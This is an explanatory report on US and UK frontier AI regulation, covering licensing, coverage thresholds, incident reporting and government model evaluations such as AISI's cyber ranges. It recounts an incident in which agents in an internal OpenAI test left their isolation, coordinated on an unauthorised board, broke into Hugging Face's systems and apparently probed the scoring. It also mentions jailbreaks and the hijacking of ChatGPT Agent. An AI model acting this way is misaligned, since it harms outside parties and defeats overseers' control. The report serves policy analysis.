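# Government Licensing, Model Evaluation and Information Sharing for Frontier AI

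## What licensing, evaluation and reporting mean for frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. For most of the technology's short history, each of these developers has decided for itself when to release a model, meaning when to give people outside the company access to it. Government evaluation, mandatory reporting and licensing can give a public authority a part in that decision, or in earlier decisions about training the model and running it inside the company (internal use).

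In a government evaluation, a public body or someone working for it tests the model. They test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. They also test how it behaves and how easily users can get round its safeguards (refusals, filters and access limits). With reporting, the government relies on what the developer tells it, for example that a new model has finished training or that one has got out of a test environment.

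A licence is permission from a public authority without which an activity is unlawful. It gives officials a legal means of stopping a release, which they may otherwise lack even if they have read every test result and report. A licence can cover training a model (a development licence), giving outsiders access to it (a release licence) or the company itself (a developer licence). The National AI Charter that Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed in October 2026 is mainly a developer licence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a public charter to operate, as national banks do, and would have to seek reapproval every ten years.

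### From publication to permission

A government's power over AI developers can range from seeing only what they publish to vetoing what they do, with several levels in between. Governments use all of these levels in other industries. *FRONTIER AI REGULATION* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) collects the examples in this table, which are ordered from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

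| Instrument | What the government gains | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The same facts as everyone else | US securities law makes companies disclose their finances in annual and quarterly reports |
| Registration | A list of who is doing what | Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the US government |
| Reporting | Facts that the public may never see | Banks regularly send information to the government |
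| Audit | An outside check on what the company claims | Large projects in finance and construction need the sign-off of external auditors |
| Power to suspend after release | The ability to stop something already under way | The US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which ends public trading in its stock |
| Permission before release | The ability to prevent it from starting | A company may sell a drug only after proper testing |

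A rule's practical effect can differ from its legal force. A licensing office with poor tests and few staff might approve everything, while a rule that only requires publication can hurt a company whose customers read what it publishes.

A power to suspend models and a requirement to license them before release may rest on the same tests, but they put the burden of proof on different parties. To suspend a model, the authority must find a danger, and people can keep using the model while it investigates. Under a release licence, the developer must show that the model meets the standard before outsiders can use it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and nobody can reliably recall them. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within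 a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, relies on suspension. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

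The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. As worded, the bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

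### Standards, visibility and compliance

Few proposals use only one of these instruments, for practical reasons. Without tests, a licensing authority has to rely on the developer's word. If no one has the power to act on test results, a developer can release a model even after testers find a serious flaw. The developer may well fix the flaw, but it is not required to. Testers also need reports to learn which models exist and when to examine them.

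The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, combines reporting and evaluation with government power to restrict models. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached. The bill provides for incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would probably need the reports and audits to make that finding.

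Anderljung and colleagues made the most influential early case for this reasoning in a July 2023 white paper. The paper has 24 authors, several of them then at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and starts from three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without anyone expecting or noticing them. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once many people have access. Capabilities also spread quickly through theft, leaks or imitation. Rules that apply only where AI is used, such as in a hospital or a power station, would come too late to address these difficulties, so the paper proposes three building blocks for regulating the models themselves.

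Standards come first because a regulator needs something to hold developers to. The paper describes a process in which developers try out safety practices with academics and civil society, the better practices become national and international standards, and some of those standards eventually become law. Its suggested initial standards would have developers assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine the model, match the terms of release to the assessed risk, and reassess when new information arrives. According to the paper, there was no robust and comprehensive set of tests in 2023 that could put such standards into practice.

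Visibility means that the regulator can see what developers are doing. The paper lists four ways to achieve this: voluntary disclosure, compulsory disclosure and reporting, audits, and legal protection for employees who report safety problems to the authorities. All four give regulators sensitive information about valuable models, so the paper recommends that they collect only what they clearly need and let few people see it.

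The paper offers three ways to secure compliance, from least to most strict. Companies can certify themselves; a supervisory authority can name offenders, fine them or shut them out of the market; or the state can require a licence to release a model, and possibly to develop one. The case for licensing development is that a model can be stolen before release, internal use already carries risks, and companies may never intend to release some models.

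The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" attaches a condition to licensing that people who cite it tend to leave out. It says licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and it warns that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers disproportionately. It also warns that early rules might become hard to change, that industry can easily capture regulators who lack expertise, and that regulation can entrench the leading companies. Some of its authors worked for those companies, so a sceptic can apply the last warning to the paper itself. Much of the present dispute is over whether the models of 2026 meet the paper's condition.

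### From the Senate hearings to the turn of 2026

By the time the white paper appeared, licensing had prominent advocates in Washington. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had called for a licensing regime to keep tools above a certain size and capability from circulating freely. A Senate subcommittee had also heard statements on licensing on 16 May 2023.

The US government chose testing and reporting. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their products before release and share information about risks. On 30 October 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Within days the United States and Britain had each set up an AI safety institute to evaluate models, but by April 2024 many companies had reportedly not let the institutes test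 their most advanced models before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

California came close to adopting binding rules. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, file a statement of compliance before release and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The developer would not have had to wait for approval after filing, so this was not a licence. Critics said the bill would concentrate power in the largest companies, although OpenAI, one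 of the largest, opposed it. The legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and could create false confidence about smaller ones.

State legislators then turned to lighter measures. California enacted a safety disclosure law in 2025. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

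Federal policy changed direction after April 2026. In June, the administration that had scrapped the Biden order created a voluntary pre-release review under Executive Order 14409. Its interventions over particular models included the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By August, five Democratic senators were demanding an explanation, complaining in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) that the oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque.

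### The position in December 2026

No US statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. The current arrangement is closer to de facto licensing, in which developers need the government's consent in practice. The heads of six technology companies also signed an accord with President Trump in September. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about internal and external safety auditors.

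Congress is considering three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, goes furthest towards licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively write the administration's current practice into law. Independent organisations, rather than officials, would test the models.

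The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards. It began as a joint bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since revised it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

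The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican, Celeste Maloy, formally backing its current version. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal of the same name.) It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after becoming law, so in the second half of 2028 if it were enacted early in 2027, but emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

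Some proposals go further than licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it, and to ban superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for legislation on 30 November. It includes independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still rejects a full pause, and Casar replied that models too powerful for humans to control should be banned.

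Any bill that fails to pass before the present Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill if Senate procedure allows, but well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. Even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) treats the veto as a reason to expect and welcome light-touch rules. The incidents of 2026 may have moved enough Republicans to make an override possible, but so far only a handful have put their names to a bill that includes a power to halt models. The next deadline for developers is 31 December,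 by which date the White House task force on AI has told them to hire external safety auditors.

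## Which developers, models and activities are covered

Legislators can use four criteria to decide whom a law on frontier models applies to: the amount of computing used to train a model, the model's capabilities, the size of the company, and the activity (training, internal use or release). Most bills combine several of these. They typically use training compute to identify the models covered, company size to determine who has the heavier duties, and the activity to determine when those duties begin.

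### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold for coverage is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, combined this threshold with a cost test. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the compute threshold alone. Under that bill, a developer could not release a model above the threshold without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts from 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

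A rule of thumb gives the approximate figure for a language model. Such a model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameter. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

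Suppose a developer has 50 trillion tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters then needs 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one with 300 billion parameters needs 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A law with a line at 10<sup>26</sup> covers the larger model and leaves out the smaller, although the two may be about equally dangerous. With this much text the line falls at about 333 billion parameters. The developer could also keep the larger model below it by stopping at 41 trillion tokens. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

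A law can apply a compute threshold before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, because the developer knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research finding singles out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 chose that figure as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4.

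Efficiency gains weaken even that rough connection. If a better training method halves the computing needed for a given level of ability, a developer can use 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match the 400-billion-parameter model with one that the law doesn't cover. Computing is also getting cheaper, so more companies can afford to exceed the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. SB 1047's sponsors added their $100 million cost test to exclude such models, but the test doesn't extend the law to capable models trained with less computing.

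Whether the law covers a model can depend on whether reinforcement learning counts toward the model's total compute. In this stage, which follows initial training on text, a model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that in 2025 industry observers put such later training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's total compute and expected the share to grow. If the share is 10 percent, the total for the 300-billion-parameter model is 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>, exactly at the threshold. At 20 percent, the total is about 1.13 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which exceeds the threshold, so the law covers the model.

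The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A regulator would still have to decide whether to count computing used to produce artificial training data, to repeat a run that crashed halfway, or to run experiments that added nothing to the final model. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the counting method that keeps it below, and officials could check only by going through its training records. A more serious weakness is that reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with relatively few operations, so even an accurate count could understate what a model can do.

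Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, opens a wider gap. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold. Generating the text, at about two operations per parameter per token, adds 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is only a tenth of the threshold, although the small model may have gained much of the ability that brought the large one under the law. The FRONTIER Act addresses one version of this problem. If the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order against a model, the order normally extends to models trained later, in substantial part, on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them,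 so it would not cover a rival that copied the model on its own.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before replying, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. A 300-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

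The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they caution that the paper could be mistaken. A developer would have to train a model of that size on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a threshold applied to each model separately does not account for the group.

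The bills limit how officials could adjust the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review them at least every two years and could only raise them. That would help with models that have become ordinary, but Congress would have to amend the law to cover a cheap, dangerous model below the thresholds. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. Officials can still use training compute to decide which models to look at early, but it is a much weaker basis for concluding that a model below the threshold is safe enough to go untested.

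### Measured capability

A law could instead apply to any model that has a specified dangerous capability. Executive Order 14409 uses this approach, with a classified threshold of cyber capability. A capability test would cover a distilled model that is good at breaking into networks, but not a huge model that isn't.

A law that covers models based on their capabilities requires someone to test for those capabilities first. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that specialists still disagree about which capabilities should cause alarm and how to measure them, and that dangerous ones may well appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. They also argue that developers have an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them would subject the developers to the law. The public currently depends heavily on developers to do this testing.

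One way around this is to base the duty to test on compute or company size, and to base any restriction on the test results. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this design, using compute to determine which models it covers. The Secretary can restrict a covered model only after finding an imminent risk that it will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control. However, the Secretary could not act against a model below the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold, whatever the evidence against it.

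### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper written before Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they take no position on whether the duties should be limited to disclosure or be as strict as nuclear licensing.

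Their central argument is that some of the worst risks come from how a developer behaves or combines its models, rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithm that makes powerful models cheap to train. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such things. Combining models can also create risks. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable autonomous model with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has the knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but they become dangerous when the company lets them work together.

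Some writers compare AI with banking and medicines. Drugs do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve each one individually. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law puts many duties on the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like a financial product than a drug, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

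Covering companies rather than individual models also has practical advantages. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do, and a legislator without technical training can follow it. This approach excludes startups, and nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, which is hard when developers constantly retrain, combine and extend existing models. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between.

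The paper also argues against regulating uses of AI, which people often recommend as the lighter alternative. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Such a rule could burden millions of harmless uses without addressing a model that deceives its developer during training.

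Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, a split would be easy to notice. The reply is convincing if the law is well drafted. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' spending toward a developer's total, but its July definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the definition could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which looks like a drafting mistake.

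The other, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread until a small company or a group of volunteers can train a model that helps people make a biological weapon. A spending test of $1 billion would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. They argue the leading companies would still need special oversight, because new risks are likely to appear at those companies first. For everyone else, they mention strict controls on possessing powerful models, which they fear would threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in making infrastructure harder to attack.

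A release licence raises a further problem because it requires a definition of a new model, which periodic reporting does not. The authority has to know what it has approved and which later changes need fresh approval. The sample wording also depends on a description of the models, since it counts only spending on systems with broad, roughly human-level abilities. Accountants can dispute which salaries and computers belong to that research, much as engineers can dispute which operations belong to training. The proposal is therefore strongest for reporting, security and internal controls. For release licences, it can identify the developers whose models need one, but another test has to determine what counts as a new model.

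### Revenue tests in laws and bills

Recent legislation bases its requirements partly on the developer's revenue. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but reserves its heavier duties for large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses revenue only to define large developers, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would have gone further by exempting every developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

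| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | None |
| SB 53, California (in force) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $500 million a year in revenue, for the heavier duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample wording | General-purpose AI | More than $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
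| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | More than $100 million in training compute | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July text), large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, over 36 months |
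| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Very large models | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research |

Revenue is easy to verify and identifies companies that can afford to comply, but it is only loosely related to danger. A laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model without selling anything. It would avoid the heavier duties under California's law and under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both revenue and spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it, as would Anthropic's framework, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), under which either revenue or spending is enough.

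The period over which money is counted also affects who is covered. A company that spends $400 million a year meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test for large developers after 36 months, with $1.2 billion, but stays well below Ball and Ramakrishnan's annual figure. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, requires the operator to have earned the $500 million from the system itself in the previous year. A newly released model would have no earnings from the previous year, so unless regulators treated it as part of an older system, the power to shut it down would not apply in its first months, when people know least about it.

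Representative Jayapal's charter framework would apply to AI companies of any size. Those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. But the framework does not define an AI company, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so it is not yet clear how many businesses it would cover.

Nearly all these tests concern developers. SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the laws California and New York enacted apply only to developers.

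### Training, internal use and release

The activity a rule covers determines how early the government can act. A rule that applies from release does not interfere with research and takes effect when people outside the company gain access to the model, but it does not cover what goes wrong inside the company. A rule on internal use covers accidents there. A rule on training covers nearly everything, but officials must judge a model before it exists.

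The federal proposals differ more on which activities trigger their rules than on any other part of coverage. The MONITOR Act applies at release and the SAFE AI Act draft at internal use, according to Hashim and colleagues. Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November applies earliest, requiring risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a covered model, and emergency orders can apply to training, internal use and release.

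"Release" also has to be defined carefully. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has not deployed a model if it gives outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. Without such an exception, a developer would need permission to give independent testers access, but a company could also use the exception to describe a generous preview for customers as an evaluation.

### The breach during a test

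A rule on release does not cover a developer's internal testing, which can also cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents (AI models acting on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face's real systems during an internal OpenAI evaluation. The evaluation prompted models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In an independent investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

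OpenAI had not released the model, so a release licence would not have applied. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the breach either.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report of the incident if the model was above the compute line. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of a model, even if it causes no deaths or financial damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, whose writer is not a lawyer, interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. The list also includes deception by a model, except in an evaluation designed to provoke it. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have needed to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or of $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company does not by itself establish that.

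Requiring testing before internal use would not have removed the danger here, because the test itself was the dangerous activity. A government evaluator who had asked OpenAI to measure the model's hacking ability might have ordered much the same exercise. A useful rule would have governed how the company separated the agents from the internet and from each other during the test, who watched them, and how fast someone could switch them off. Such conditions could form part of a development licence. They also fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, because they concern the company's procedures and apply to whichever model it is testing.

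### Open weights

Release matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot take the weights back. According to Biometric Update, the ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill expressly includes open-source release, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of a model that customers could already use online can count as a substantial modification, which requires the developer to publish a new report. That is reasonable because people who have the weights can remove protections that the developer controls as long as the model stays on the developer's computers.

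An emergency order does little to contain a model once its weights have been published. The Secretary can order the developer to stop distributing the model, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that disobeys for penalties of up to $10 million a day. But neither step deletes copies on private computers, and the order does not bind people who downloaded the weights independently.

However strict it is, a licence for closed models can therefore delay public access to new capabilities only by about as long as the makers of open-weight models need to catch up. Suppose they trail by six months and the best of them are outside the law's reach. If officials hold a closed model back for two months, its capabilities reach the public two months late. If officials refuse to license it at all, similar capabilities arrive about six months after the closed model would have come out.

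Several factors can change that limit. Delaying a closed model's release may also slow competitors that learn from its outputs. The lag in general ability may differ from the lag in the particular skill that worries officials. The relevant lag is that of the best open-weight developer the law does not cover, because a domestic company above the threshold would need permission to release its own model.

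The value of a short delay depends on what people do with it. Six months might be enough to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, but would help much less against a biological threat if defences take years to build. Delay also hampers defenders, because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, the most advanced models are likely to be among the best tools for protecting infrastructure. This is a reason to let trusted defenders use a model before everyone else.

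### Developers abroad

The FRONTIER Act has no separate clause for foreign developers that serve American users over the internet without an office in the United States. It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which very probably includes a foreign developer that sells access to Americans.

The size tests fit foreign developers less well. AI development spending counts only if the company pays or incurs it in interstate or foreign commerce. In U.S. law, foreign commerce ordinarily means commerce between the United States and other countries. A foreign developer that pays its engineers and buys its computing entirely in its own country could argue that none of this spending counts, and that it is therefore not a large developer. A court might disagree, but Congress could prevent the dispute by counting worldwide spending.

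Enforcement is the larger obstacle. An American regulator cannot easily inspect training records or accounts in a country that refuses to cooperate, so it may be unable to establish how much compute a developer used or how much it spent. It can, however, test a foreign model's capabilities without the developer's help once the model is available online. If the weights are public, it can also count the parameters, but it still needs an estimate of the training tokens to calculate the compute.

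If the tests go badly and a developer with no American assets ignores an order to withdraw the model, fines will have little effect. The Secretary would then have the most leverage over businesses in the United States, because an emergency order also binds anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the developer. That might include an American cloud company running the model on the developer's behalf. It is less likely to include one that downloaded the weights and offers the model independently. Such a company did not train the model, so it is not obviously a frontier developer either. If it fine-tunes the model, its status is uncertain, because the bill adds the original training run to later modifications but does not make clear whether the full total counts for a company that performed only the last step.

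## What a government evaluation can and cannot show

Officials deciding on a model's release need several facts about it. A capability test measures what the model can do when testers push it as hard as they can. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would be quicker. A safeguard test measures how much effort an outsider needs to get forbidden help from it. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a model whose filters stop every criminal from getting forbidden help may still attack a computer system that nobody asked it to touch.

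The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British science department, has published results of all these types. Its work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good example of how an evaluation runs.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Testers first need access. OpenAI and other developers have granted it under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI. The developer and the testers have to agree on which version of a model the testers will get and whether its filters will be on.

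The testers then choose a threat and build tasks that resemble it. AISI began with capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It still uses 95 of them, at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But each puzzle tests one skill, and a real attack takes dozens of linked steps. Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute therefore started building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, around the risks it wanted to study.

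One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial scouting to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

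Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of steps is useful because it distinguishes a model that fails at the last step from one that fails at the first, even though neither finishes the attack.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks, because the range had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. That failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first.

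Safeguards need a separate test, in which experts try to get round them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 AISI had succeeded with every system it had tested. But over several generations of models, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, had risen from minutes to several hours. Such a test measures how many hours of skilled work it takes to defeat the safeguards, and that number can fall again. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

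The testers report the flaws they find to the developer, which can then fix them. In July 2025 the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The centre's experts found two flaws that seemed harmless because other protections blocked them. They then combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent. About half the time, this attack could take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI credits the partnership with quick repairs. It had an interest in praising the arrangement, but a working attack is strong evidence regardless of who reports it.

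Finally, AISI retested Mythos Preview in May 2026, using a newer version of the model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

By then the institute needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional research company. It has much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4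 hours and cost $168.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the result's limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the simulated company had none of the cloud services that most real companies use. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

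*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, supports that caution. It tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category.

### What ten attempts can establish

Three finished attacks in ten attempts prove that a model can finish the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it will. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from 3 to 6 successes between April and May is weak evidence of improvement, because on Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The better evidence is that the newer version also finished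 Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did.

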